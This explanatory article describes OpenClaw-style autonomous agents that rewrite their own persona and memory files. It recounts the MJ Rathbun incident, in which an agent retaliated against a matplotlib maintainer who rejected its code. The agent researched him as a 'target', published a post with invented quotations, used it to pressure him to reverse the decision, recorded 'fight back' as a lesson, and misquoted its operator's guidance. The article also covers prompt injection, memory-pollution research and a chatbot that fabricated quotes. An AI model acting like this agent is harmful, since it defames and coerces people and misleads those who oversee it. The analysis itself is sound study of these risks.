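# Open-source autonomous agents that edit their own personas and run with little supervision

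## How the frameworks work

An autonomous AI agent is a program in which a language model (software that produces text in response to text) chooses and carries out actions on a computer. Since late 2025, several groups of programmers have released free software that lets anyone run such an agent at home. The agent runs around the clock and keeps its memory in ordinary text files. It can edit these files, including the one that describes its character. Some of these agents post on social networks, join group chats and propose changes to other people's software projects, often with nobody monitoring them.

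In February 2026 an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun, which could edit its own persona, published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a charting library. Anyone who doesn't know how an agent's parts fit together will find it hard to judge whether such conduct comes from the language model, the files around it or the person who set the agent up. OpenClaw is the best-known software for running such agents.

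### OpenClaw and its relatives

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published the program as Warelay on 24 November 2025. It became CLAWDIS in early December and Clawdbot in early January. Trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, led Steinberger to rename it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, and he settled on OpenClaw on 30 January. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he would join OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026.

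Interest grew quickly, and by May 2026 the project had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers store and review code, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026). A star is a kind of bookmark, so the figure is a better measure of curiosity than of use.

Most of the documented uses are mundane. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the traces that OpenClaw leaves on a disk and describes an assistant that sends email, controls a web browser, manages calendar appointments and handles local files. Pirch and colleagues also describe agents controlling smart-home devices, configuring services and, at the riskier end, trading stocks. Freelancers and small businesses have used OpenClaw to find sales leads. On an ordinary day, an agent following the default instructions in OpenClaw's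 *AGENTS.md template* checks two to four times for urgent unread email, events in the next day or two, mentions on social media, and the weather if its owner might go out. These lists don't include counts, so they don't show what share of agents post in public or contribute to software projects.

OpenClaw soon had imitators. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists seven, including NanoBot, a deliberately small version, and IronClaw, whose developers put security first. The paper describes a common design in which the agent can use its editing tools to change its own files, including its persona. Pirch and colleagues examined NanoBot and IronClaw directly and found that both keep the agent's identity in Markdown files, which are plain text with a few formatting marks. The two projects are therefore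 reasonable examples of this design, although Zhang and colleagues describe self-editing as a feature of the frameworks in general and ran their experiments only on OpenClaw.

Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, also has a persona file and saves memories by itself. It is less clear whether the agent edits its persona file, because Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* advises the owner to edit it.

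### The model and the framework

An agent has two separable parts, a language model and a framework, though people tend to use one name for the whole. The language model takes in text and returns text. On its own it cannot open a file, remember yesterday's conversation or start work at a set time. The framework, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, a schedule and channels to act through. OpenClaw is a framework and contains no language model.

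The operator is the person who sets up an agent, writes its first instructions and keeps it running. For a home assistant, this is usually the owner it serves. The operator picks the model in a settings file and can switch to another later. The agent's files stay in place, so an agent with the same name, memories and persona may run on one company's model in March and another's in April.

Most operators rent the model from a provider, a company that serves it over the internet and can monitor or refuse its use. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without a provider. OpenClaw supports both, and its *Heartbeat* documentation page gives a small downloadable model as an example of how to make routine checks cheaper. The choice affects which model-level safeguards apply, meaning the refusals and values that developers train into a model and the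 filters and monitoring that a provider runs around it. An operator who runs an open-weight model at home gets whatever safeguards were trained into it, without the provider's monitoring.

### What the model receives

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs continuously on the operator's own machine or a rented server. It connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and Slack. When a message arrives, the gateway checks whether the sender is allowed to talk to the agent and, if so, passes the message to a session.

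A session is one run of the model with its own working context, the text available to the model. It begins when the framework loads the agent's files and can include many exchanges. It ends when someone resets it or when an automatic reset occurs, such as a daily one. The next session starts without the old conversation, so anything that should carry over must be in a file.

OpenClaw stores the files in a folder called the workspace. Zhang and colleagues list seven files that the version of 24 January 2026 loaded at the start of a session. The current file map in OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* shows a slightly different arrangement.

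| File | Contents | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | Loaded every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Loaded every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | Loaded every session, with a budget of 4,000 characters |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name, style and emoji | Still a standard file |
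| TOOLS.md | Notes on local equipment, such as server and camera names | Now a section of AGENTS.md |
| MEMORY.md | Selected long-term facts and decisions | Loaded only in the private session with the owner |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Checklist for timed wake-ups | Replaced by scheduled jobs |

There is also a dated note for each day, a raw log from which the agent later picks what to keep. OpenClaw recommends reading today's and yesterday's notes at the start of a session.

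SOUL.md is OpenClaw's persona file, a plain-text description of who the agent is and how it should behave. Persistent state means this file and all others that are kept between sessions and that the framework reloads into the model's input. Transcripts of old conversations also stay on disk, but a new session does not begin with them, so they are mainly useful to investigators.

After installation, the agent asks the operator what its name should be, how it should speak and how it should address people. Pirch and colleagues call this step hatching. The agent writes the answers into its identity files and then deletes the file that contained the instructions for the procedure.

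All of this is text that the model reads, and the framework does not enforce it. A line in AGENTS.md against deleting files makes deletion less likely, but the command that deletes files still works. Pirch and colleagues point out that security rules in these files also act only through the model, so later text can override them. Limits that hold whatever the model produces, such as sandboxing and approval settings, have to be enforced elsewhere in the software.

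### From a message to an action

Pirch and colleagues trace a simple request through an agent: the owner wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. First the framework assembles the system prompt, the block of standing text that precedes the conversation. In their notation it is

p_s = f(I, M_e, T, S, C_e),

where I is the agent's identity, M_e the memory relevant to the event, T the available tools, S the descriptions of its skills and C_e the context of the session so far. The owner's request becomes the user prompt, p_u. The framework puts the two into a list and sends the list to the model.

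The model answers with text, which may include a tool call, written as the name of a tool and the values it needs, in this case a weather service and the owner's town. The framework recognises the call, runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back to the model, which may now return a call that writes the spreadsheet. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the framework reaches its step limit, and the gateway then delivers a final reply. OpenClaw also records each call and its result in a transcript.

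A tool is a program that does something, such as sending an email or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A skill is a written description of how to reach a goal with the available tools. The model reads the description and chooses which tools to call, so the same skill can lead to different actions under a different model or after a different conversation. Marketplaces offered more than a million skills by the time Pirch and colleagues wrote.

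The operator's rules, the owner's request, and any web page or email that a tool has fetched all go into one growing list. This allows prompt injection, where the model mistakes text in a fetched page or email for instructions. Pirch and colleagues found that all four frameworks they tested, including OpenClaw, put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

In a long session, the list eventually becomes too long for the model to take in. The framework then replaces the older part with a summary. Depending on the settings, it first has the model choose which parts of the conversation to save to the long-term files. An agent may therefore write to its memory because the conversation got long, even if its owner didn't ask it to remember anything.

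### Work that starts without a message

An OpenClaw agent responds to messages, as a chatbot does, but it also wakes on a timer to check for work without one. This timed wake-up is called the heartbeat. In spring 2026 the default interval was 30 minutes, or an hour under some kinds of Anthropic login. At each heartbeat, the framework sent the model a standard prompt with instructions to read HEARTBEAT.md if it existed, follow it strictly, and not revive old tasks from earlier conversations. If nothing needed attention, the model was supposed to reply with a fixed code word, which the gateway removed so that the owner saw nothing.

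A heartbeat is a full turn of the model with all its tools. The checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, might contain two lines about the inbox and the calendar. OpenClaw skipped the heartbeat to save money if the file was empty, but if the file was missing, the heartbeat went ahead and the model decided what to do.

By default, the heartbeat ran in the same session as the owner's conversation. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model processed it like another message from the user. Anything the agent read during the heartbeat, such as an email, a news feed or a post on Moltbook (a social network for agents), stayed in the context it later used to answer its owner. The chat window hid the prompt and the intermediate steps. Operators could run each heartbeat in a separate session, which OpenClaw recommended mainly to cut costs.

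Scheduled jobs are the second way an agent can start work without being asked. A job can run once at a set time, at fixed intervals or on a calendar pattern such as every Monday at nine. Gruber and Hilgert found these jobs stored in their own file, with a separate log of each run, so an investigator can identify activity that no message prompted.

OpenClaw has since merged the two mechanisms. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a heartbeat is now an ordinary scheduled job, and the running software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. First setup creates one job, "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation when the agent is idle. If the owner deletes the job, a restart does not recreate it. Each job has a private note that the agent can rewrite while the job runs. Little has changed for the owner, because the agent still wakes every half hour and reads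 instructions it may have written itself.

On these occasions, the default instructions let the agent tidy its memory files, check on projects, update documentation, and commit and push its own changes (record them in a project's history and upload them) without asking. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* required the agent to ask before sending emails, tweets and public posts. By late November, the template allowed messages and posts that the user had asked for, and required the agent to ask only before public actions that the user had not requested. The newer rule is more practical because the agent doesn't need permission to send an email it has just been told to send, but it also leaves more to interpretation. An operator who once tells an agent to contribute to open-source projects has arguably requested every public comment that follows, and the model has to judge whether that is so.

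### How the agent rewrites its own files

An agent writes to a file with an ordinary tool call, and the default instructions encourage it to do so. The AGENTS.md template includes the warning that "mental notes do not survive a restart". Under these instructions, an agent should document its mistakes and record lessons in AGENTS.md itself or in the relevant skill. Every few days, it should review its daily notes, move what is worth keeping into the long-term files and delete what is out of date.

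AGENTS.md holds the agent's operating rules, and OpenClaw loads it in every session. A lesson that the agent records there therefore becomes one of its rules rather than a note to consult later.

The agent can also revise its persona. The default text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." After short passages on helpfulness, opinions, privacy and tone, it ends, "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." Just above that is an instruction to tell the user about any change, but the template relies on the model to follow it and does not require the owner's consent before an edit. In spring 2026, the default setting also sent no heartbeat output to the owner's messaging channels. If an agent revised its persona during a heartbeat and mentioned the change only in its closing reply, the owner would not have received the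 message.

OpenClaw's developers present a strong personality as an attraction. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* offers a prompt that owners can paste into the chat to have the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md. The prompt calls for strong opinions, permits swearing, and tells the agent to delete every rule that might appear in an employee handbook. The guide also advises owners who want a stable personality to keep the file short and under version control, and to leave operating rules in AGENTS.md. A new workspace starts with version control if the operator has installed Git, a program for recording versions of files, but someone still has to save the versions and compare them.

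Many such edits can gradually move an agent's described character away from the one its operator set, a change called persona drift. A file that differs from the template does not prove drift, because the operator can edit it too. MJ Rathbun ran with an altered persona file, and determining who altered which lines requires separate evidence.

### Why a single write lasts

Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, put the start of a session into one line:

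C₀ = W ∥ u

C₀ is the model's starting context, W is the persistent workspace memory, u is the user's instruction, and ∥ means that the framework joins the two texts end to end. The formula is a simplification, since OpenClaw leaves MEMORY.md out of group chats and provides only recent daily notes, but it is close to accurate for files such as AGENTS.md and SOUL.md.

Suppose that during some session the agent adds a line d to one of those files. The workspace changes from W₀ to W₁ = W₀ ∥ d. The next session, with a new instruction u₂, begins from

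C₀ = W₁ ∥ u₂ = W₀ ∥ d ∥ u₂

and the one after that from W₀ ∥ d ∥ u₃. Nothing in this sequence removes d. Unless the agent, the operator or some program deletes the line, it stands in front of the model at the start of every later session, whatever the instruction is about. An ordinary remark in a conversation, by contrast, loses its effect when the session ends, unless somebody writes it down. The model's parameters stay the same throughout. All of the change is in the text, so an operator who deletes the line undoes it, and an operator who switches to another model passes it on.

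In a hypothetical but typical case, an operator asks an agent to fix a bug in an open-source calendar program. The agent writes the fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review. A maintainer, one of the people, often volunteers, who decide which changes enter the project, comments that bug fixes should come with a test that fails without the fix. At its next heartbeat, the agent reads the comment, adds the test and, following its default instructions, records a lesson in AGENTS.md: "Every bug fix needs a test that fails without it."

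The next day the operator starts a new session and asks the agent to repair a different program. The earlier conversation is no longer in the agent's context, but the lesson is, in the same file and form as the operator's own rules. The model will probably write a test for this repair too, which most projects would welcome. But the maintainer spoke for one project, and the recorded lesson applies to all of them. The line also doesn't show that it came from a stranger's comment. If the agent had misread her and recorded that maintainers prefer long pull requests, that mistake would have carried over to the second session in the same way.

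Ma and colleagues used 30 workplace tasks to test whether the model obeys what it finds in W. They put a harmless convention into the agent's memory, that its documents should include a short review of risks and assumptions. The agent included the review in 14 of the 30 tasks with the convention in memory and in none without it. The quality of its work hardly changed. It met 43.5 per cent of the grading criteria with the convention and 46.4 per cent without it. The test used one convention placed in memory, and a line in SOUL.md might affect behaviour more or less strongly.

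Ma and colleagues also tried to counteract the convention without removing it. The agent followed the convention in none of the 30 tasks when the user's instruction contradicted it, but still followed it in four when another line in memory discouraged additions that nobody had requested. They trace the problem to the flat structure of the workspace, where OpenClaw loads a user's preference, the agent's own summary and a claim from a web page without marking which takes priority. Both countermeasures worked by adding a stronger instruction, which an owner can write only after thinking of the behaviour to prevent.

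## The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, rejected a pull request from MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent with the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. Within about two hours of submitting its code, the agent had looked up his record and published a post attacking him by name. Maintainers reject pull requests every day, so an agent that submits many of them will have some rejected.

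*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) puts matplotlib's use at about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh told the story in four posts over the following days, and the agent gave its side on its blog and GitHub. The sequence of events is therefore fairly clear, even though the agent's operator stayed anonymous.

### The pull request

On GitHub, maintainers describe bugs and possible improvements in numbered entries called issues. Issue 31130 suggested a faster way for matplotlib to combine lists of numbers. Suppose one list holds the horizontal positions of three points (1, 2, 3) and another holds the vertical positions (4, 5, 6). The existing function, column_stack, alternates between the lists, writing 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6 into memory. The replacement, vstack followed by a transpose, copies each list in one go, as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and then changes only how the program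 reads the rows and columns. This produces the same table in less time. The swap is safe only where the lists have matching dimensions, and the agent reported finding three such places in matplotlib's code.

The agent made the swap in pull request 31132. It claimed that the operation now took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, and called this a 36 per cent speedup. That figure is really the reduction in running time:

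(20.63 − 13.18) / 20.63 ≈ 0.36

The speed itself rose by 57 per cent, since 20.63 / 13.18 ≈ 1.57. An anonymous forum commenter called nimble caught the slip and pointed out that the agent had copied the timings from the issue. Shambaugh likewise writes that he found the improvement, described the solution and ran the benchmarks himself. The agent's own work was to find the places where the swap was safe and edit them.

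Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the issue than the change would have taken him, because he wanted a beginner to make it. The issue was labeled "Good first issue", which matplotlib uses for easy tasks that introduce people to the project. He closed the pull request, commenting that "this issue is intended for human contributors".

The maintainers also required a human in the loop for any new code, someone who could demonstrate that they understood the change. They had introduced this rule after coding agents brought a surge of low-quality submissions. A November 2025 copy of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* already contains a section on restricting generative AI, including an instruction not to post a language model's output as comments on GitHub. Shambaugh therefore had two grounds for closing the pull request that predated the dispute and were unrelated to the quality of the code.

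### The post about Shambaugh

The agent replied with a blog post of about 1,100 words, *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*. According to Shambaugh, the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that began on a Tuesday evening, which puts it early on Wednesday 11 February.

A second post by the agent, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), describes how it prepared the first. The agent used GitHub's command-line tool, which it also used to submit code, to fetch Shambaugh's public profile and list the issues and pull requests he had opened at matplotlib. The note "Research the target" appears above these commands. The search found at least seven accepted pull requests in which Shambaugh had himself improved matplotlib's performance.

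The agent used this list to accuse Shambaugh of hypocrisy, because matplotlib had merged his 25 per cent speedup and he had closed the agent's pull request for a 36 per cent one. A maintainer who works on performance can set one small improvement aside for newcomers without being a hypocrite, though the comparison sounds damning to someone who knows nothing else about the case. The 36 per cent figure that the agent accused him of suppressing came from benchmarks he had published himself.

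The post then speculated about Shambaugh's motives. The agent first presented this as what it thought had happened, but soon stated flatly that the pull request had "threatened him". It then invented his thoughts and put them in quotation marks, in the first person, beginning "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" Shambaugh had written nothing of the kind, but a hurried reader could easily take the passage for a quotation. He reports that the post presented other hallucinated details as fact too. The post concluded that he was insecure and was protecting his "little fiefdom".

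The agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about Shambaugh and used what it found to argue that he was "better than this".

Much of the post's force came from the language of discrimination. Its first heading was "When Performance Meets Prejudice", and the agent ended it by asking readers whether they would let people like Shambaugh decide who may contribute. This presented a rule about who is responsible for code as a judgement on a class of contributors. Shambaugh later told the agent that it could have found the reasons for the rule in the issue's comments or the project's guidelines. The post mentioned the exclusion but did not explain the purpose of a first issue, and without that explanation the closure looks arbitrary.

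The agent then commented on the closed pull request, addressing Shambaugh and linking to the post. Willison (2026), in a blog entry also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes the end of the comment: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

### Lessons, an apology and more pull requests

*Two Hours of War* has the layout of an engineer's work log. The code change comes first, under the headings "What I did" and "What I learned". The attack follows in the same format under the heading "Counterattack", and after it a list of technical obstacles, such as a wrong web address that had forced the agent to delete its comment and post it again. Rathbun drew four lessons from the episode:

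- Some contributors will block AI submissions whatever their technical merit.
- "Research is weaponizable", meaning that a person's contribution history can serve to expose hypocrisy.
- Blog posts create a permanent record of bad behaviour.
- "Fight back" and don't accept discrimination quietly.

None of the four allows that Shambaugh might have had a good reason. The agent also planned to watch for his response, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents as part of a case for "AI contributor rights".

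The post leaves open whether the agent also recorded "Fight back" in AGENTS.md, where the line would have become one of its standing rules.

Shambaugh replied in the pull request's discussion, explaining the policy and calling the post a wholly inappropriate response to a closed pull request. He wrote that personal attacks like these would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how the situation developed. He also wrote that a contributor who disagreed with a decision should begin by asking for an explanation.

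The agent published an apology before the 59 hours were over. The original post stayed online, so anyone who searched for Shambaugh's name could still find the accusation without the apology.

The agent also kept submitting code. On 12 February Willison described it as still active across a range of open-source projects and blogging as it went. Shambaugh reports no further attacks and writes that the operator left the agent running for six days after the post. Shambaugh then asked the operator to shut it down, and the account became inactive.

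During those days the agent also commented that blaming the operator was too simple, because an operator can do little to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". This is wrong, since an operator can also stop the program, switch the model or revoke the agent's access to GitHub. The agent also mentioned an instruction to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers. It said the instruction came only after the matplotlib incident, but named itself as the source. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised readers not to give it much weight.

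### Whether matplotlib should have taken the code

The agent's argument was better than its tone suggests. Shambaugh had published the task, described the solution and measured the benefit, and the agent had done the task. He raised no technical objection when he closed the pull request, so the agent was right that he had based his decision on who the contributor was. The change would save matplotlib users the same microseconds whoever made it.

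This case is strengthened by Shambaugh's later admission, in a post, that the maintainers wouldn't have merged the code from anyone. After further discussion, they had decided that the performance gain was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth the effort. A reader named John commented under the post that the two explanations for the rejection conflict. He argued that if the change was worthless, a human beginner would have wasted the effort too and been just as annoyed. John thought the maintainers could have avoided the drama by rejecting the code because of its performance instead of its author.

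The maintainers' reply is mainly about the work of reviewing code. In *agentic smack down*, Fuqua quotes the maintainer Tim Hoffmann: "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code." An agent can produce a pull request in minutes and send others to a dozen projects the same day, but a volunteer has to read each one. Reviewing a beginner's first attempt is also slow, but the project may gain a long-term contributor. Shambaugh considers the same effort wasted on "ephemeral AI agents".

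The maintainers were trying to recruit people who might stay with the project or help review other people's work. There is no reason to expect either from the agent, although "ephemeral" is a little too strong for one with memory files.

John's objection shows that the issue was a poor choice for a beginner. The technical verdict also came after the closure, so it can't have been the reason for it. As another reader replied, though, a submission can both break the rules and have faulty code, and a person whose code fails at least learns from the feedback. The maintainers closed the pull request to keep the task for a newcomer, and that reason holds however good the agent's code was. "Judge the code" would settle the matter only if fast code were all that matplotlib's maintainers wanted from a pull request.

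By June 2026, matplotlib had expanded its rule, and its *Contributing guide* prohibited bots and agents from interacting directly with the project, including by opening issues, submitting pull requests or commenting. Maintainers close AI-generated pull requests on good first issues and ask contributors to disclose any use of AI on the standard pull request form. People may still use AI to understand the existing code, get ideas for a solution or translate their comments, provided they could have solved the problem without it. In late February, contributors to NuttX, an operating system for small devices, began a vote on adopting matplotlib's wording.

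### Readers and reporters

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. The number is very rough, because it is his impression of the discussions he happened to read, and he was the target. More usefully, he observed that people who sided with the agent had generally followed a direct link to its blog, while those who started from his own account or the full GitHub discussion tended to side with him. He doesn't think the first group was foolish, because the post was well made and checking each of its claims takes far more work than reading it.

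Shambaugh also had advantages that most targets would lack. He knew at once that the author was an AI agent, so he had no reason to fear an obsessive stranger. He had experimented with such agents himself and had already arranged for his personal details to be removed from commercial databases. He could also spend hours on a reply, which went online at 16:22 UTC on 12 February, the day after the attack. The story later reached the *Wall Street Journal* and the blog of the security specialist Bruce Schneier, where *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) linked to Shambaugh's posts. The first commenter there objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

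In his first post, Shambaugh worried that other AI systems would find the accusations and repeat them, for instance when an employer asked a chatbot to assess his job application. When he asked several chatbots about the case, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two of his readers suggested that a test phrase was the cause. People had filled the agent's GitHub pages with this phrase, which makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue when they read it, whatever the subject.

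On the afternoon of Friday 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. His blog blocks AI programs from reading its pages, and he guessed that somebody had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made up plausible ones when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica pulled the article the same afternoon, according to a staff message that a reader copied under Shambaugh's post.

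Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), dated 15 February, confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called their publication a serious failure of the site's standards. It said the case appeared to be isolated. The site's senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility, and Futurism's *Drawing Lines* later confirmed that the site had dismissed him.

Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it, because some readers had taken the retraction to mean that the attack itself was in doubt. Otherwise, he saw the episode as an example of accountability working. A publication with a name and a reputation had made a false statement, readers knew whom to complain to, and it issued a correction within two days. Nobody could pressure MJ Rathbun's operator in the same way, because the operator's identity was unknown.

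### Whether it was an influence operation

Shambaugh wrote that, in security jargon, he had been the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". In plain language, he said, an AI had tried to bully its way into people's software by attacking his reputation.

Matplotlib is in the supply chain of many programs, meaning the outside code they depend on, so anyone who gets a harmful change past its maintainers can reach many computers without attacking any of them directly. This gives attackers a reason to pressure the maintainers. Neugebauer (2024), in the conference talk *An Obvious Statement About Open Source*, described a case from that year in which maintainer burnout was "weaponized" in an attack involving remote login software.

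Shambaugh was a gatekeeper in this sense. The agent also tried to influence people. It appealed to the public, linked the post where his colleagues would see it, and listed making the accusation a permanent public record among its achievements. Willison, too, read this as an attempt to coerce a maintainer into approving code.

"Operation" fits less well, because it suggests planning, persistence and usually some disguise. MJ Rathbun acted through one account under its usual name, published its methods the same day, and then apologised. It had written down further steps, including an appeal to the other maintainers, but there is no sign of a sustained campaign. The supply-chain part also needs qualifying, because the change Shambaugh refused was harmless and he had designed it himself. Nobody has reported hidden or malicious code in it.

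Shambaugh also discusses the case as an example of blackmail, which seems less accurate. A blackmailer makes a threat and offers to hold back if the victim complies. The agent published at once without making a threat, so Shambaugh had no chance to prevent publication by merging the code. The case is closer to public retaliation, intended partly to change the decision.

His alarm doesn't depend on the label, however. Two commands and some public data were enough to produce an attack that persuaded a fair number of strangers. The method would work just as well for someone whose pull request did contain malicious code, and that person could run many agents at once. It is harder to settle whether the attack was "autonomous". The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went online.

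## Who wrote the attack, and what the persona file shows

The evidence about who controlled MJ Rathbun during the attack varies in quality. Anyone can check the agent's public activity on GitHub, but most of the other evidence, including the persona file, comes from an anonymous operator with an obvious reason to play down their part.

### The activity record

Shambaugh asked his readers to help analyse the account, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how. Shambaugh extended the method to collect fuller data, which he put online. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared about eight hours into this 59-hour block.

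Nobody works at a steady pace for 59 hours, so a program must have done most of the work. But the GitHub record is very weak evidence against a person giving the agent instructions, because the operator could have sent a one-line order to attack Shambaugh in a private chat and the GitHub activity would have looked the same. Shambaugh called the steady activity good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but he accepted in the same post that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack.

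Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which can sometimes show when an account's owner sleeps. But the agent spent much of its time responding to other people, so he thought the plot mostly reflected the habits of GitHub users in the United States.

The agent's work log contains some smaller signs of a program at work. Rathbun reports that the computer couldn't find GitHub's command-line tool until the agent gave its full path, and that the agent saved the post in two folders because it was confused about its website's layout. These problems don't show whether the agent acted on its own, because an agent following orders would have had them too.

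### The operator's account

Six days after the attack, the operator published a statement on the agent's blog. bb88 quotes its opening in *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*. The operator claims to be human, declines to give a name and refers to "the last two weeks or so" with the agent. If the agent was that new, it had been running for little more than a week when it attacked Shambaugh.

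Shambaugh reproduces much of the statement. The operator wanted to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software, and thought of the project as "a kind of social experiment". The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the operator's own. The operator switched between several models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The virtual machine protected the operator's personal data, but not the people the agent dealt with on GitHub.

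The operator told the agent to set up and manage its own scheduled jobs for almost everything. The agent used these jobs to check for mentions, look for projects, submit pull requests and respond to issues. It also had instructions to blog frequently and document its engagement on GitHub, so the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The operator's messages were usually five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent mentioned a comment on a pull request, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

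If this is true, the agent already had standing instructions to blog about its dealings on GitHub and to answer people without checking first, so it needed no special order to write publicly about the rejection. It is still unclear why it wrote a personal attack, since a plain account of the closed pull request would have satisfied the same instructions.

The operator denies ordering the attack or reviewing the post. One line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator almost certainly left out a "not", because the line comes between two other denials and the statement is carelessly typed.

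When the agent reported the negative feedback, the operator replied "you should act more professional", and claims to have said nothing else about it. In a GitHub comment, the agent quoted this guidance differently, as "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing" (tokens are the pieces of text by which providers measure use). Both accounts put the guidance after the attack, which supports the operator. The operator may have given more instructions than they admit, or the agent may have misquoted them. The agent's quotations aren't reliable, since it had just attributed an invented one to Shambaugh.

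On 12 February Willison wrote that it wasn't clear whether the owner was paying any attention. By the operator's own account, they were paying some attention. They knew people had reacted badly, but they have not explained why they kept the agent running for six days after the post.

### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack autonomously, without the operator's instruction, review or approval. He gives a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. He gives a 5 per cent chance that a human posed as an AI, either by writing the post or by manually prompting a chatbot to write it. These are his personal estimates, and he didn't calculate them from a model.

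Much of his case for autonomy shows only that a language model wrote the text, and an operator who ordered the attack would also have had the agent write it. The agent researched and wrote two posts of about a thousand words too quickly for a person working by hand. The posts contained obvious factual errors of the kind that models make, and their style was typical of AI writing. The operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a more wandering argument. It also used curly apostrophes, where the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggests that somebody wrote it in a word processor.

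A smaller group of facts does help show whether the agent acted on its own or was directed. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll were directing it. There was little reason to expect a post about a closed pull request to attract a large audience, and the operator eventually came forward, though they could have stayed silent. Shambaugh also argues that the post stayed online after the apology because no operator was present to remove it. This is less convincing, because the operator admits to hearing about the negative feedback, and someone who wanted the attack online would also have left it there.

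One reason to suspect that the operator directed the attack is that nobody can verify their story. The operator could message the agent throughout the 59 hours and publish on its blog. Shambaugh notes that they waited six days, gave a half-hearted apology and might have wanted attention or amusement. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN an hour or two after the story began to spread, which would have given its creator a financial motive to keep the story going. Shambaugh thinks the creators were more likely opportunists with no link to the operator.

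A reader named Évelyne argued under his post that the attack was too sharp a break from the rest of the agent's blog. She suspected that the operator had been role-playing through the agent, took the rejection personally and used the character as cover. The tone did shift, but a rejection based on what the agent was could also have prompted a model to change its tone, especially with a persona file like this one.

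Shambaugh cites two reasons to think the attacker was a human posing as an AI. There had been no earlier attack of this type, and an early Tsinghua University estimate attributed 54 per cent of activity on Moltbook to people masquerading as agents. He notes that the estimate might include people who merely prompted their agents. Another reader, Giovanni, identified the account's profile photograph as Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who specialised in crustaceans, and wondered whether a human had made up the character. Kim Bruning replied that an OpenClaw agent without a crab or lobster reference would be stranger. A person may well have chosen the name, but would still have needed a program to keep the account active for 59 hours.

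The gap between autonomy and direction is smaller than 75 and 20 per cent might suggest. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the existing odds by a likelihood ratio L. L is the probability of seeing the evidence if the operator directed the attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if the agent acted alone:

new odds of direction to autonomy = (20 / 75) × L

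The two explanations become equally likely when the result is 1, so L must be 75 / 20 = 3.75. New evidence would have to favour direction over autonomy by 3.75 to 1.

Suppose a chat log showed that the operator sent the agent a message in the two hours between the pull request and the post, but the message's content was missing. An operator who directed the attack would almost certainly have sent one. If an inattentive operator had a one-in-four chance of sending one, L would be 1 / 0.25 = 4, which is enough to make direction slightly more likely than autonomy. Facts that Shambaugh has already considered don't count again, because the 75 and the 20 already reflect them.

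### What the persona file contains

The operator also published MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md. The table compares it with OpenClaw's default template and with the rewriting prompt in OpenClaw's personality guide.

| Subject | MJ Rathbun's file | Default template | Rewriting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Your a scientific programming God!" | "You're becoming someone" | No equivalent |
| Opinions | Strong ones, without hedging | Have opinions and disagree | Strong ones, without hedging |
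| Conflict | "Don't stand down" and push back | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Criticism | Call things out, with charm over cruelty | No equivalent | Call things out, with charm over cruelty |
| Free speech | Always support the First Amendment | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Public actions | No caution | Be careful with emails, tweets and anything public | No caution |
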